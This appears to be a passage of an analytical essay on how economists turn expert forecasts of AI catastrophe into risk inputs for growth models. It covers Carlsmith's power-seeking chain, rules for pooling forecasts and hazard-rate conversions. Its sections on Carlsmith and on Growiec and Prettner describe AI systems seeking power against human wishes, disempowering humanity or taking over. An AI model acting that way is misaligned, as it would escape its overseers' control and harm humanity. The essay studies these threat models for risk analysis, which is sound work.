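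Rapid AI progress might also change other risks, for example by helping people to prevent pandemics or to start them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and two-thirds in the rapid one. If AI's 2% in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, that total is about 7%, compared with the 15% that experts gave for the rapid scenario. That leaves about 5% for all other causes in both scenarios, so these experts do not seem to expect faster AI progress to change the other risks much. The calculation mixes medians of different quantities, and the match between the two 5% figures may be partly luck.

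Neither scenario exactly matches the condition a growth model needs. AI that is only a capable assistant in 2030 may become far more capable by 2045, so the 2% still includes the risk from advanced AI that arrives late. A planner who could permanently rule out advanced AI would therefore avoid more than eight points of risk. The rapid scenario is closer to "given arrival", but it covers only early arrival.

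A single conditional probability doesn't account for the date of arrival, which matters because both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. If they are right, q is lower for later arrivals. Suppose q is 10% for an arrival today and halves with every 20 years of delay, and arrival again comes at 5% a year. The hazard still starts at 0.5% a year, but after 20 years it is 0.1% instead of the 0.2% implied by a constant q, and the total risk over all time is about 6% instead of 10%.

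### A chain of six steps

Before Growiec and Prettner drew their tree, Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what having power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gave each step in the argument a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

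| By 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power against human wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
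| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The risk to take from Carlsmith's chain depends on which steps the economic model already assumes. For a model that begins when the systems become feasible, the risk is 5.1% divided by 65%, or about 8%. If the model begins when people also have strong reasons to build them, the risk is about 10%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, a year after he first made the report public. If his first step stayed at 65%, the risk given feasibility rose above 15%. None of the six steps is extinction, so a model of extinction would also need the probability that disempowerment kills everyone.

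Carlsmith discusses the objection that splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities biases the answer downwards. He associates this objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. One reason for the bias is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, their product is 74%, but someone who never gives a step more than 80% will get at most 26%.

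People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three failures has a 90% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each failure then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true probability of all three is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the problem is hard. Someone who accounted for this would put the first failure at 50%, the second at 82% given the first, and the third at 89% given the first two. Carlsmith's last steps resemble this example, since a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems seeking power would be strong evidence that they are hard to stop.

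The third complaint is that the catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. For example, people might deploy unsafe systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith agrees that the product of his step probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version to test the effect of the number of steps. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again give about 5%. This is weak support, because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. A short chain can also hide how many things must go wrong. When he entered low and high values for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the choice of probabilities matters more than whether there are three steps or six. Carlsmith has other doubts that would lower the estimate. The argument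 describes a very specific future, which predictions of this kind usually get wrong, and he discusses it mostly with people who already worry about AI. The objection to using many steps is a good reason to treat 5% as low for someone who accepts his steps, but not to prefer any particular higher number.

Carlsmith expects some careless developers to use systems that may be unsafe, and competition to push others to do the same. The planner in a growth model decides for everyone and could wait until the systems were safer, so a real-world forecast, even one conditional on arrival, probably overstates the risk that the planner would have to accept. The forecast is the right input for judging whether the benefits of AI, as companies and governments are actually developing it, are worth the danger.

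## Reducing conflicting estimates to one input

Forecasters disagree less when they estimate the same event under the same conditions, but they still disagree. When respondents to the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey were asked to assume AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. A growth model usually takes one number, so the economist needs a rule for combining the estimates.

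The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, the AI researchers' was 5%, and the concerned group's median at the end of the 2023 collaboration was 20%. These medians describe different events and periods, so pooling them directly would be a mistake. This section instead illustrates the rules with a hypothetical case in which three people answer the same question with 0.38%, 5% and 20%.

| Rule | Pooled risk | If the lowest answer were one in a million | If the highest answer were 60% |
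|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.24% | 6.3% |

The median stays at 5% no matter how high the highest estimate is. This prevents a careless estimate of 60% from distorting the economist's input, but it also discards the information in a well-founded estimate of 60%.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks any of the three estimates may be right but can't tell which. High answers dominate it, as they did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Here, the 20% estimate makes up almost four-fifths of the total.

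The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% becomes 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives 0.037, which converts back to a probability of 3.6%. This method reduces the influence of high outliers and increases the influence of low ones. If even one forecaster answers zero, the pooled risk is zero, regardless of the other estimates.

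### Rival theories and private information

If each of the three views has a one-third chance of being right, the chance of survival is the average of 99.62%, 95% and 80%, which is 91.5%. An expected-welfare calculation should therefore use the arithmetic mean of the three risks, 8.5%. Using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.6%, would leave out more than half of the expected loss.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues for the arithmetic mean. In its example, two experts put an event at 1% and 10%, and a listener who knows nothing about the subject can't tell whom to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which the essay calls a bad answer. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5%, which matches the expected frequency if each expert is right in half of such situations. In 2,000 of them, the event would happen about 10 times in one half and 100 times in the other,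 or 110 times in total.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify than the arithmetic mean when forecasters know different things. Suppose an outsider says 10% because she knows little, and an insider who has seen private documents says 0.1%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the pooled estimate should fall. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, but the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%.

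The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the economist pools the forecasts before or after updating them on news. If all three forecasters learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, she gets 6.9% either way. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 15.6% if she pools first and 14.5% if she updates first. The results differ because the news also makes the pessimist more likely to be the one who is right, so equal weights no longer fit.

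The geometric mean of odds has also predicted slightly better than the median and the arithmetic mean on ordinary questions. It beat both in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014), which compared pooling rules on 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). But the Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events, while a planner who relied on 1% when the true chance was 5% would overlook four-fifths of the expected loss.

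The disagreement over AI risk seems to come more from conflicting theories than from people having different information. In the 2023 collaboration, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and nobody seems to have had a private fact that would settle the question. This favours using the arithmetic mean for welfare calculations. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on whose estimates the economist includes, since a few very high ones can double it.

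Samotsvety took the geometric mean of its members' odds to get a 9.7% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year. The arithmetic mean of the same six answers is 17.3%. Without the member who said 1%, the geometric figure would be 14.8% and the arithmetic one 20.6%, so the most sceptical member had more influence under the group's method than under the arithmetic mean. One forecaster wrote of swinging between 0.2% and 20% and wondered about averaging the two geometrically, which gives about 2%. If both estimates are equally likely to be right, the fair betting probability is about 10%.

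### Weights and whole distributions

An economist could give better forecasters more weight. On the Metaculus questions, giving recent predictions more weight improved the arithmetic mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, a bigger gain than switching to the geometric mean of odds.

There is little basis for weighting forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views about 2100. Even with a heavy weight on a low estimate, the arithmetic mean can stay well above it. If the person who said 0.38% gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, the pooled risk is 2.8%, about seven times that person's estimate. Most of this comes from the 20% estimate, which adds 2 percentage points even with a 10% weight.

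Another option is to run the model once for each forecaster and average the resulting welfare, instead of pooling the forecasts first. If the risk is one-off and growth is the same in every run, this gives the same welfare as running the model once with the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. The results differ when forecasters also disagree about growth.

Suppose the future is worth 100 without advanced AI and 0 if humanity does not survive. A sceptic expects a 0.38% risk from AI and a future worth 101 if humanity survives. A believer in rapid progress expects a 20% risk and a future worth 124. Averaging the risks and the gains separately gives an 89.8% chance of survival and a future worth 112.5, for an expected value of 101, so the planner adopts AI. But the two forecasters' expected values are 100.6 and 99.2, which average 99.9, so the planner should refuse. Averaging separately goes wrong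 because it mixes part of the sceptic's low risk with part of the believer's high growth, a combination neither forecaster expects.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Forecasters can be uncertain about each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, Bates argued that people who ignore this uncertainty overestimate the danger.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They assumed that AGI is invented and gave a probability for each step of a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% average when Bates asked about the overall risk directly.

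Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations (the Fermi paradox). A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%. Bates offered this as the community's best guess but insisted that the spread mattered more than any single figure.

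The products are mostly low because one low answer makes a product small, and no later answer can make up for it, since a probability can't exceed 100%. In a chain of two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are low, but the arithmetic mean of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 50%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the typical product without changing the average.

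The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 products was about 9.7%, so the last part of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes entirely from the choice of mean. Bates described the products as the risks in different worlds that humanity might inhabit. If so, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean. Worlds with a risk of 50% or more make up 5% of the total, and they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

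The earlier fall, from 18.7% to 9.7%, happened because Bates's step averages were geometric means of odds, which gave extra influence to respondents who were nearly certain that a step would happen. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the same answers gives about 9.7% without any simulation.

Drawing each step's estimate from a different respondent also ignores correlations between a person's answers. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may well think it will be hard to contain. In the two-step example, if half the respondents give 10% to both steps and the other half give 90% to both, the products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. In Bates's survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and pooling the results by the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3% instead of the simulated 1.6%. Removing extreme answers to each step raises the simulated figure to about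 7%.

Bates's result also depends on describing catastrophe as a series of things that must all happen. If survival instead requires several things to go right, uncertainty would make the typical risk higher than the average. For example, if survival needs two successes, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, the typical risk is 91% and the average is 75%. Bates acknowledged that the conclusion holds only under particular structural assumptions.

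The spread is still useful to a planner who can learn more before deciding. The three answers of 0.38%, 5% and 20% average 8.5%, so a planner with a cutoff risk of 6% should refuse AI if it relies on the average. If research could show which answer was right, the planner could go ahead if it was 0.38% or 5%. Bates looked for the questions whose answers best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones, and found that the most useful concerned containment, meaning whether people could stop a misaligned AI from becoming powerful enough to disempower them.

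### Averaging rates and averaging survival

Pooling is more delicate when the input is an annual hazard. Suppose the economist gives half the weight to a forecaster who expects a hazard of 5% a year and half to one who expects none. Averaging the rates gives 2.5%, which is correct only at the start. The economist should average the two survival probabilities:

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.05t) + ½

For any set of forecasters with weights w and constant hazards h, the pooled hazard is

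h(t) = Σ w h exp(−ht) / Σ w exp(−ht)

| Years from now | Weight left on the 5% view | Pooled hazard per year | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk at a constant 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.3% | 32% | 39% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.4% | 46% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 50% | 92% |

The hazard falls because survival is evidence against the pessimist. A world with a 5% hazard would probably have ended within 50 years, so people still alive then have good reason to think the pessimist was wrong. Neither forecaster expects the hazard to decline, and the decline comes only from the economist's changing view of which of them is right.

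Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found the same pattern for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. With continuous compounding, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $368 today at 1% and 91 cents at 7%, an average of $184. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives $18. As the date moves further away, the 7% case contributes a shrinking share of the average, and the effective rate approaches 1%.

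Economists still argue about Weitzman's result for interest rates, partly because Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the long-run rate approach the highest estimate. The dispute doesn't affect hazards, because the planner's formula uses the survival probability directly, and averaging it is ordinary probability theory. A constant hazard in a growth model works like an addition to the discount rate, so Weitzman's result carries over. High estimates have the most influence on the pooled hazard in the early years, but in the long run it approaches the lowest rate that anyone in the pool believes in.

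Averaging the rates instead of pooling the survival probabilities can reverse a planner's decision. Jones's planner never starts the AI at a constant hazard of 2.5%, the average rate. In his simple model with logarithmic utility, a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and each year of AI use adds 0.1 to that. With the pooled survival probability, 20 years of use gives an expected value of 0.68 × 8, or 5.5, which is less than the 6 from not starting. The expected value passes 6 after about 52 years and reaches 0.50 × 16, or about 8, after a century. The planner would therefore start the AI and have no reason to stop it later. Nobody should take this result literally, because a century of 10% growth would raise consumption 22,000-fold, and the planner would be accepting a risk of nearly 50% that everyone dies.

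Averaging forecasters' hazard rates directly causes little error when the rates are low. With half the weight on 0.1% a year and half on zero, the correct risk over a century is 4.8%, compared with 4.9% at a constant 0.05%, the average of the two rates. Economists can avoid the error by averaging the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date and then calculating a hazard rate from those averages.

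### The objection that no pooled figure means anything

Every pooling rule assumes that the individual forecasts contain information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these forecasts contain too little information to guide governments. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful.

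An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no such reference class for AI catastrophe. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government decisions.

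That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't assess a forecaster's skill at estimating very rare events from their record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, this forecaster's answer is 10,000 times too high. Yet telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

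Pooling doesn't remove a bias that forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the penalty for answering zero is infinite if the event happens. This last argument is weaker. As they say in a footnote, such a score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. The mean of a lopsided range may be well above the median, but an expected-welfare calculation needs the mean.

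A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked that these policies also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government that must justify itself to citizens, but it doesn't help an economist, because a welfare calculation has no default answer that stands until someone disproves it.

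Leaving the risk out of a growth model sets it to zero. That is below the median estimate of the superforecasters, the group Narayanan and Kapoor say they would rely on if they had to rely on any. With no risk, Jones's planner would run the AI forever. An economist who omits extinction because the estimates are poor is therefore using a more extreme estimate than almost any forecaster's, without defending it.

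Another reader raised a harder problem for economists, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of disaster if nobody does anything to stop it. But people build AI, and developers work on making it controllable as part of making it useful, so a forecast of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how much safety work people will do. A model in which the planner can pay for more safety needs the risk at each level of spending, and pooling today's forecasts doesn't provide that.

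Modellers can report the cutoff risk instead of relying on one pooled figure. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* makes a similar recommendation for forecasters who advise governments, arguing that the exact distribution of p(doom) matters less than what level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable.

The choice of pooling rule then matters only for some cutoffs. If the cutoff is 30%, the planner should adopt AI on any of the three answers of 0.38%, 5% and 20%, and if it is 0.1%, the planner should refuse on all of them. With a cutoff of 6%, the arithmetic mean of 8.5% leads to refusal, while the median and the geometric mean of odds lead to adoption. The cutoff depends on assumptions about growth and the value of life. Economists can estimate the value of life from the pay people accept for dangerous jobs, but they have no such evidence for growth under advanced AI.

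## How published models have set the risk

Economists who include extinction risk in growth models have rarely pooled forecasts in any of these ways. Most chose a round number to show how the model works, or solved for the highest risk a planner should accept. The few who started from a forecast changed its size or the period it covered.

### A hazard inside the discount rate

The best-known extinction rate in economics comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review reduced the weight of future welfare by 0.1% a year, with a separate term to allow for future people being richer. Stern argued that welfare matters equally whenever people live, so the only good reason to discount it for time alone is that future people may never exist. The 0.1% is therefore a constant hazard that covers every cause of extinction and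 is not specific to AI. Over a century, it gives an extinction probability of 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%.

A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A planner with a discount rate of ρ multiplies welfare t years from now by exp(−ρt). If humanity faces a constant hazard m, the planner also multiplies by the probability of survival, exp(−mt). The product is exp(−(ρ + m)t), so the planner behaves like someone who faces no risk and discounts at ρ + m. AI researchers' estimate of a 5% risk over a century, about 0.05% a year, would raise a discount rate of 1% to 1.05%.

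A one-off risk does not work like a discount rate, because it cuts the expected welfare of every later year by the same percentage.

Growiec and Prettner use the equivalence to add pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids to their model by replacing ρ with ρ + m. This works only if the decision about AI leaves m unchanged. AI might lower m by designing vaccines, or raise it by designing pathogens. Growiec and Prettner also note that the discount rates economists use may already reflect people's fear of extinction. An economist who takes Stern's 0.1%, which covers all causes, and adds a separate hazard for AI counts part of the risk twice.

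### A rate for use and a risk at adoption

Jones used no forecast in either of his models of AI adoption. In the model with an annual hazard, he made up the rates of 1% and 2%. The model's years are not calendar years, which matters to anyone who wants to replace those rates with a forecast. To keep the model simple, Jones let all the growth and danger happen at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The number of years measures how intensively the planner uses AI.

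As a result, the level of consumption at which the planner stops depends only on the growth rate divided by the hazard. This ratio is 10 at 10% growth and a 1% hazard, and still 10 at 20% growth and a 2% hazard. An economist can therefore calibrate this model without knowing when the danger comes. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to multiply consumption by ten and sees a 3% chance that it kills everyone before consumption reaches that level. The ratio is ln(10) / −ln(0.97), or about 76. With 10% growth, the hazard is then 0.13% a year. The estimates of consumption growth and extinction risk should come from the same forecaster.

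His other model solves for the cutoff risk and so needs no value for it, but it does assume that each person has a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes in any year, equivalent to a life expectancy of 100 years. This rate is part of the discount rate in the formula. Jones pointed out that ordinary mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. If both were constant hazards, only their sum would matter to an individual.

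He used δ for the annual hazard in one model and for the one-off probability in the other. A reader who copies "δ = 1%" without checking which model it comes from may therefore mistake a one-time risk for an annual one.

### From a 5% survey answer to a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. The answer depends on the size of the risk, so he needed a value for it. He cited AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the medians were 5% or 10% and most means exceeded 10%. He then set the risk in his model at 1%, with a range from 0% to 2%, and called the range "relatively conservative".

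He did not explain the step from 5% to 1%. The top of his range is less than half of the lowest median he cited. The survey's general question has no time horizon, whereas his model needs a risk for roughly the next ten years. Some reduction is therefore reasonable, but its size depends on what the respondents meant.

| Reading of the survey answer | Ten-year risk if the answer was 5% | Ten-year risk if the answer was 10% |
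|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard over 100 years | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Constant hazard over 20 years | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All the danger comes with advanced AI, which has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years | 1% | 2% |
| All the danger falls in the next ten years | 5% | 10% |

Jones's 1% risk for the decade matches a 10% answer spread evenly over a century. It also matches a 5% answer if the danger comes with advanced AI, which has a one-in-five chance of arriving within the decade. If the respondents meant 5% spread evenly over a century, 1% is twice what their answer implies. It is conservative only if they expected a large part of the danger soon. Jones could have justified the number by stating one of these assumptions.

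The paper relies more on a comparison with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and the United States reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Jones wrote that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or higher. His 1% is about three times the Covid figure, and he also tried 0.5%.

"Conservative" here means that a low risk weakens Jones's own case for spending on safety. For an economist asking whether to adopt AI at all, a higher risk would be the conservative assumption, because a low risk makes adoption look better.

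Jones defined the 1% as the risk if nobody spends anything on safety. The AI researchers presumably assumed some safety work, since companies and universities already do it. Their estimates would be higher for a world without it. This is a second reason, besides the time horizon, why a survey answer doesn't directly give the parameter's value.

The rest of the risk function comes from assumptions that Jones varied widely, not from forecasters. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Spending 1% of GDP each year for ten years, or a tenth of a year's GDP in total, would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.97%. Jones let the removable share range from 0% to 100%.

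Jones also used different periods for the risk. He described a 1% risk over two decades when he introduced the model, but over "the next decade or so" when he chose the parameter values. He then varied the period from 5 to 20 years while keeping the risk at 1%, which is about 0.2% a year over 5 years and 0.05% a year over 20. In another run, he widened the range of risks to between 0% and 10%. The average of that range, 5%, equals the survey's usual median, so this run comes closest to using the researchers' answer as they gave it.

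### Extinction at takeover or later

Jones's one-off risk leaves no room for an AI system that behaves well for decades and then fails. To allow for this, Growiec and Prettner wrote the risk as a survival function, M(t), which gives the probability that humanity is still alive t years after an AI takeover. If m(s) is the hazard at time s, then

M(t) = exp(−∫ m(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

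With a constant hazard m, the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−mt), the formula Jones used. The hazard can also rise, fall or jump over time, and Growiec and Prettner describe five kinds of failure that produce different hazard paths.

- The AI does not value human life at all and uses the energy and materials people need for something else. Survival drops to zero at takeover.
- The AI pursues too narrow a version of human welfare, which leaves out something essential such as fresh water or oxygen. People survive until the AI finds a way to produce what it values without the part it ignores, and then they all die.
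- The AI pursues too wide a version, which counts something deadly as a benefit, such as a new addictive drug. People again survive until a particular date.
- Growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution, dangerous weapons or people's loss of purpose, and the hazard rises gradually.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it. They may or may not manage to rebuild.

An annual rate describes only the gradual case well. If everyone dies on a single date, the hazard is zero before that date, and spreading the risk evenly would place some deaths in years that had no risk.

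In most of their calculations, Growiec and Prettner treated one feature of the danger as unknown, such as its probability or its date, and solved for the value at which the planner is indifferent. They picked numbers for the other features without a source. For instance, when they solved for the probability that AI is misaligned from the start, they set the chance of a later failure at 0.003% and its date at 50 years after takeover.

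Calculating what a planner would pay to avoid the danger from AI requires a complete set of values, so one paper uses illustrative scenarios in its probability tree. One scenario has a 10% chance of extinction at takeover and, if humanity survives that, a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later, for a total of 19%. Another uses 1% for each chance, for a total of about 2%.

Growiec and Prettner present the 2% as consistent with Yann LeCun's estimate, which they list as below 0.01%. Their scenario for LeCun gives only a 0.5% chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over, but the model starts at takeover, so the risk in it is about 200 times the figure they attribute to him. LeCun never gave the 2%, and citing it as a sceptic's forecast would misrepresent him.

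### Danger that rises with technology

For the gradual case, Growiec and Prettner adapted a hazard from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, two economists who had modelled existential risk in an economy run by people. In their more recent version, as Growiec and Prettner restate it, the hazard is

m(t) = m̃ C(t)^ε x(t)^β

Here C is consumption, which rises with technology, and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up to reduce the risk. The constant m̃ sets the overall level of the hazard. The exponent ε sets how quickly the hazard grows as people get richer, and β sets how much it falls when they give up a larger share of output. If ε is 1, the hazard doubles whenever consumption does, unless people give up a larger share.

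This form ties the hazard to economic growth. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.05% a year, ε is 1, and x stays the same. After 50 years, the hazard is about 0.14% a year with 2% annual growth and 7.4% with 10% growth. A modeller who starts both economies at the survey's annual rate therefore assumes a far higher future risk for the faster-growing one.

A forecast of one cumulative probability cannot determine m̃, ε and β together, because many combinations would produce 5% over a century. Forecasts for several dates would narrow the choice, but a modeller would also need to know how much consumption growth and safety spending the forecasters expected. None of the surveys or tournaments asked for all of these.

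Growiec and Prettner used two milder versions without the safety term. In one, the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly when consumption grows at a steady rate. They solved for ε, but an economist could instead fit it to a forecast, such as a 10% chance of extinction within 75 years. If the hazard starts at zero, it has to reach 0.28% a year by year 75, twice the constant rate that gives the same total risk. The risk in the first ten years is then 0.2%, against 1.4% under the constant rate.

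In the other version, the hazard rises with consumption but levels off at a maximum. Growiec and Prettner fixed the speed of this rise. If consumption starts at 1, the lowest level they allow, the hazard reaches half its maximum after about 32 years when consumption grows at 30% a year, and after about 190 years when it grows at 5%. To calculate what a planner would pay, they set the maximum at 0.0001% a year, or at most 0.01% in a century. They chose such a small number to get a result for every combination of growth and discount rates, so it doesn't indicate how dangerous AI is.

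### 75% in 18 months

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, started from a much higher risk over a much shorter period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The example covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan interprets as an irreversible loss of human control. Gan stresses that the results follow from the example's judgements and are not estimates.

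The 75% is already conditional on the takeoff happening, so Gan does not need a separate probability that it will happen. Gan also counts danger only during the takeoff, assuming that an AI still under control at the end can help keep its successors safe. By the standard conversion, a survival probability of 25% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. Spread evenly over the takeoff, it would be 7.7% a month.

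Gan does not spread it evenly. The hazard for each unit of progress grows exponentially with the capability of the AI, and Gan chose the growth rate so that the second half of the capability range carries three times as much hazard as the first half. Progress is also slow at first and fast at the end, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. The lab reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard therefore falls in the last three months, and the monthly hazard rises from 0.5% at the start to 120% at the end. (A whole month at that last rate would give a 70% chance of catastrophe.)

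The last three months account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard but a smaller share of the probability of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard over the first 15 months is 0.35, which gives a 29% chance of catastrophe. Over the last three months it is 1.04, which gives a 65% chance if no catastrophe has happened by then. The chance of reaching that point is only 71%, so the last three months contribute about 46 of the 75 percentage points of total probability.

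Gan also divides the risk by its cause, and assumes an even split. Half comes from the time spent with an AI of a given capability, because a system in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other half comes from the steps to more capable systems, whose properties nobody knows in advance. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction earlier, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a similar one.

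The split between danger from time spent and danger from steps determines how the risk changes if AI development slows down. If the lab takes twice as long to pass each level of capability and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, the danger from time spent doubles and the danger from steps stays the same. With an even split, the cumulative hazard rises to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%. If all the danger came from steps, the probability would stay at 75%, and if it all came from time, it would rise to 94%. The AI Futures Project's single figure is consistent with all three splits.

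In Gan's model, safety research reduces all later hazard, and the group's 75% estimate already accounts for the safety work that a lab would do at full speed. Gan therefore works backwards to find the hazard without that work, which is 5.6 a month at the end of the takeoff instead of 1.2. Jones skipped this adjustment when he used 1% as the risk with no safety spending. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan uses the group's judgement that strict outside assessment of companies would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, an acknowledged simplification, and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

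### Where the 25% comes from

Gan reran the scenario with lower risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The 25% comes from Samotsvety's 2022 forecast of a takeover by misaligned AI, and the other two come from surveys of AI researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model with a risk range of 25% to 75%.

Samotsvety's forecast covers the 78 years to 2100, but Gan's scenario applies the 25% probability to 18 months. Keeping the full 25% makes sense if the takeoff is certain to happen before 2100 and all the danger falls within it. Spreading the forecast evenly over the 78 years would give about 0.55% for 18 months, which is too low for a takeoff because a takeover is far more likely then than in an ordinary year.

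Both conditions are open to doubt, and correcting for them moves the risk estimate in opposite directions. If the chance of a takeoff by 2100 is 80%, the risk given a takeoff is 25% / 80%, or 31%. If also only half of that risk falls within the 18 months, the estimate drops to about 16%. The same corrections apply to the survey medians, which also include extinction from misuse, while Gan's model is about AI that escapes control.

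The rerun is still informative because even the lowest of these inputs is much higher than the annual rates elsewhere in the literature. A 25% risk over 18 months corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29, about a fifth of the main scenario's, or a constant hazard of 19% a year.

### The inputs in common units

This literature uses a 1% risk over three different periods. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that governments cap the existential risk from each company at 1% a month. Jones used 1% a year for the risk from using AI and 1% over about a decade for the risk that spending might reduce. These are equivalent to annual risks of about 11%, 1% and 0.1%. The next table converts the values from the published models to annual hazards.

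| Model | Value | Where it came from | Constant hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% a year from all causes | An ethical argument about discounting | 0.1%, without end |
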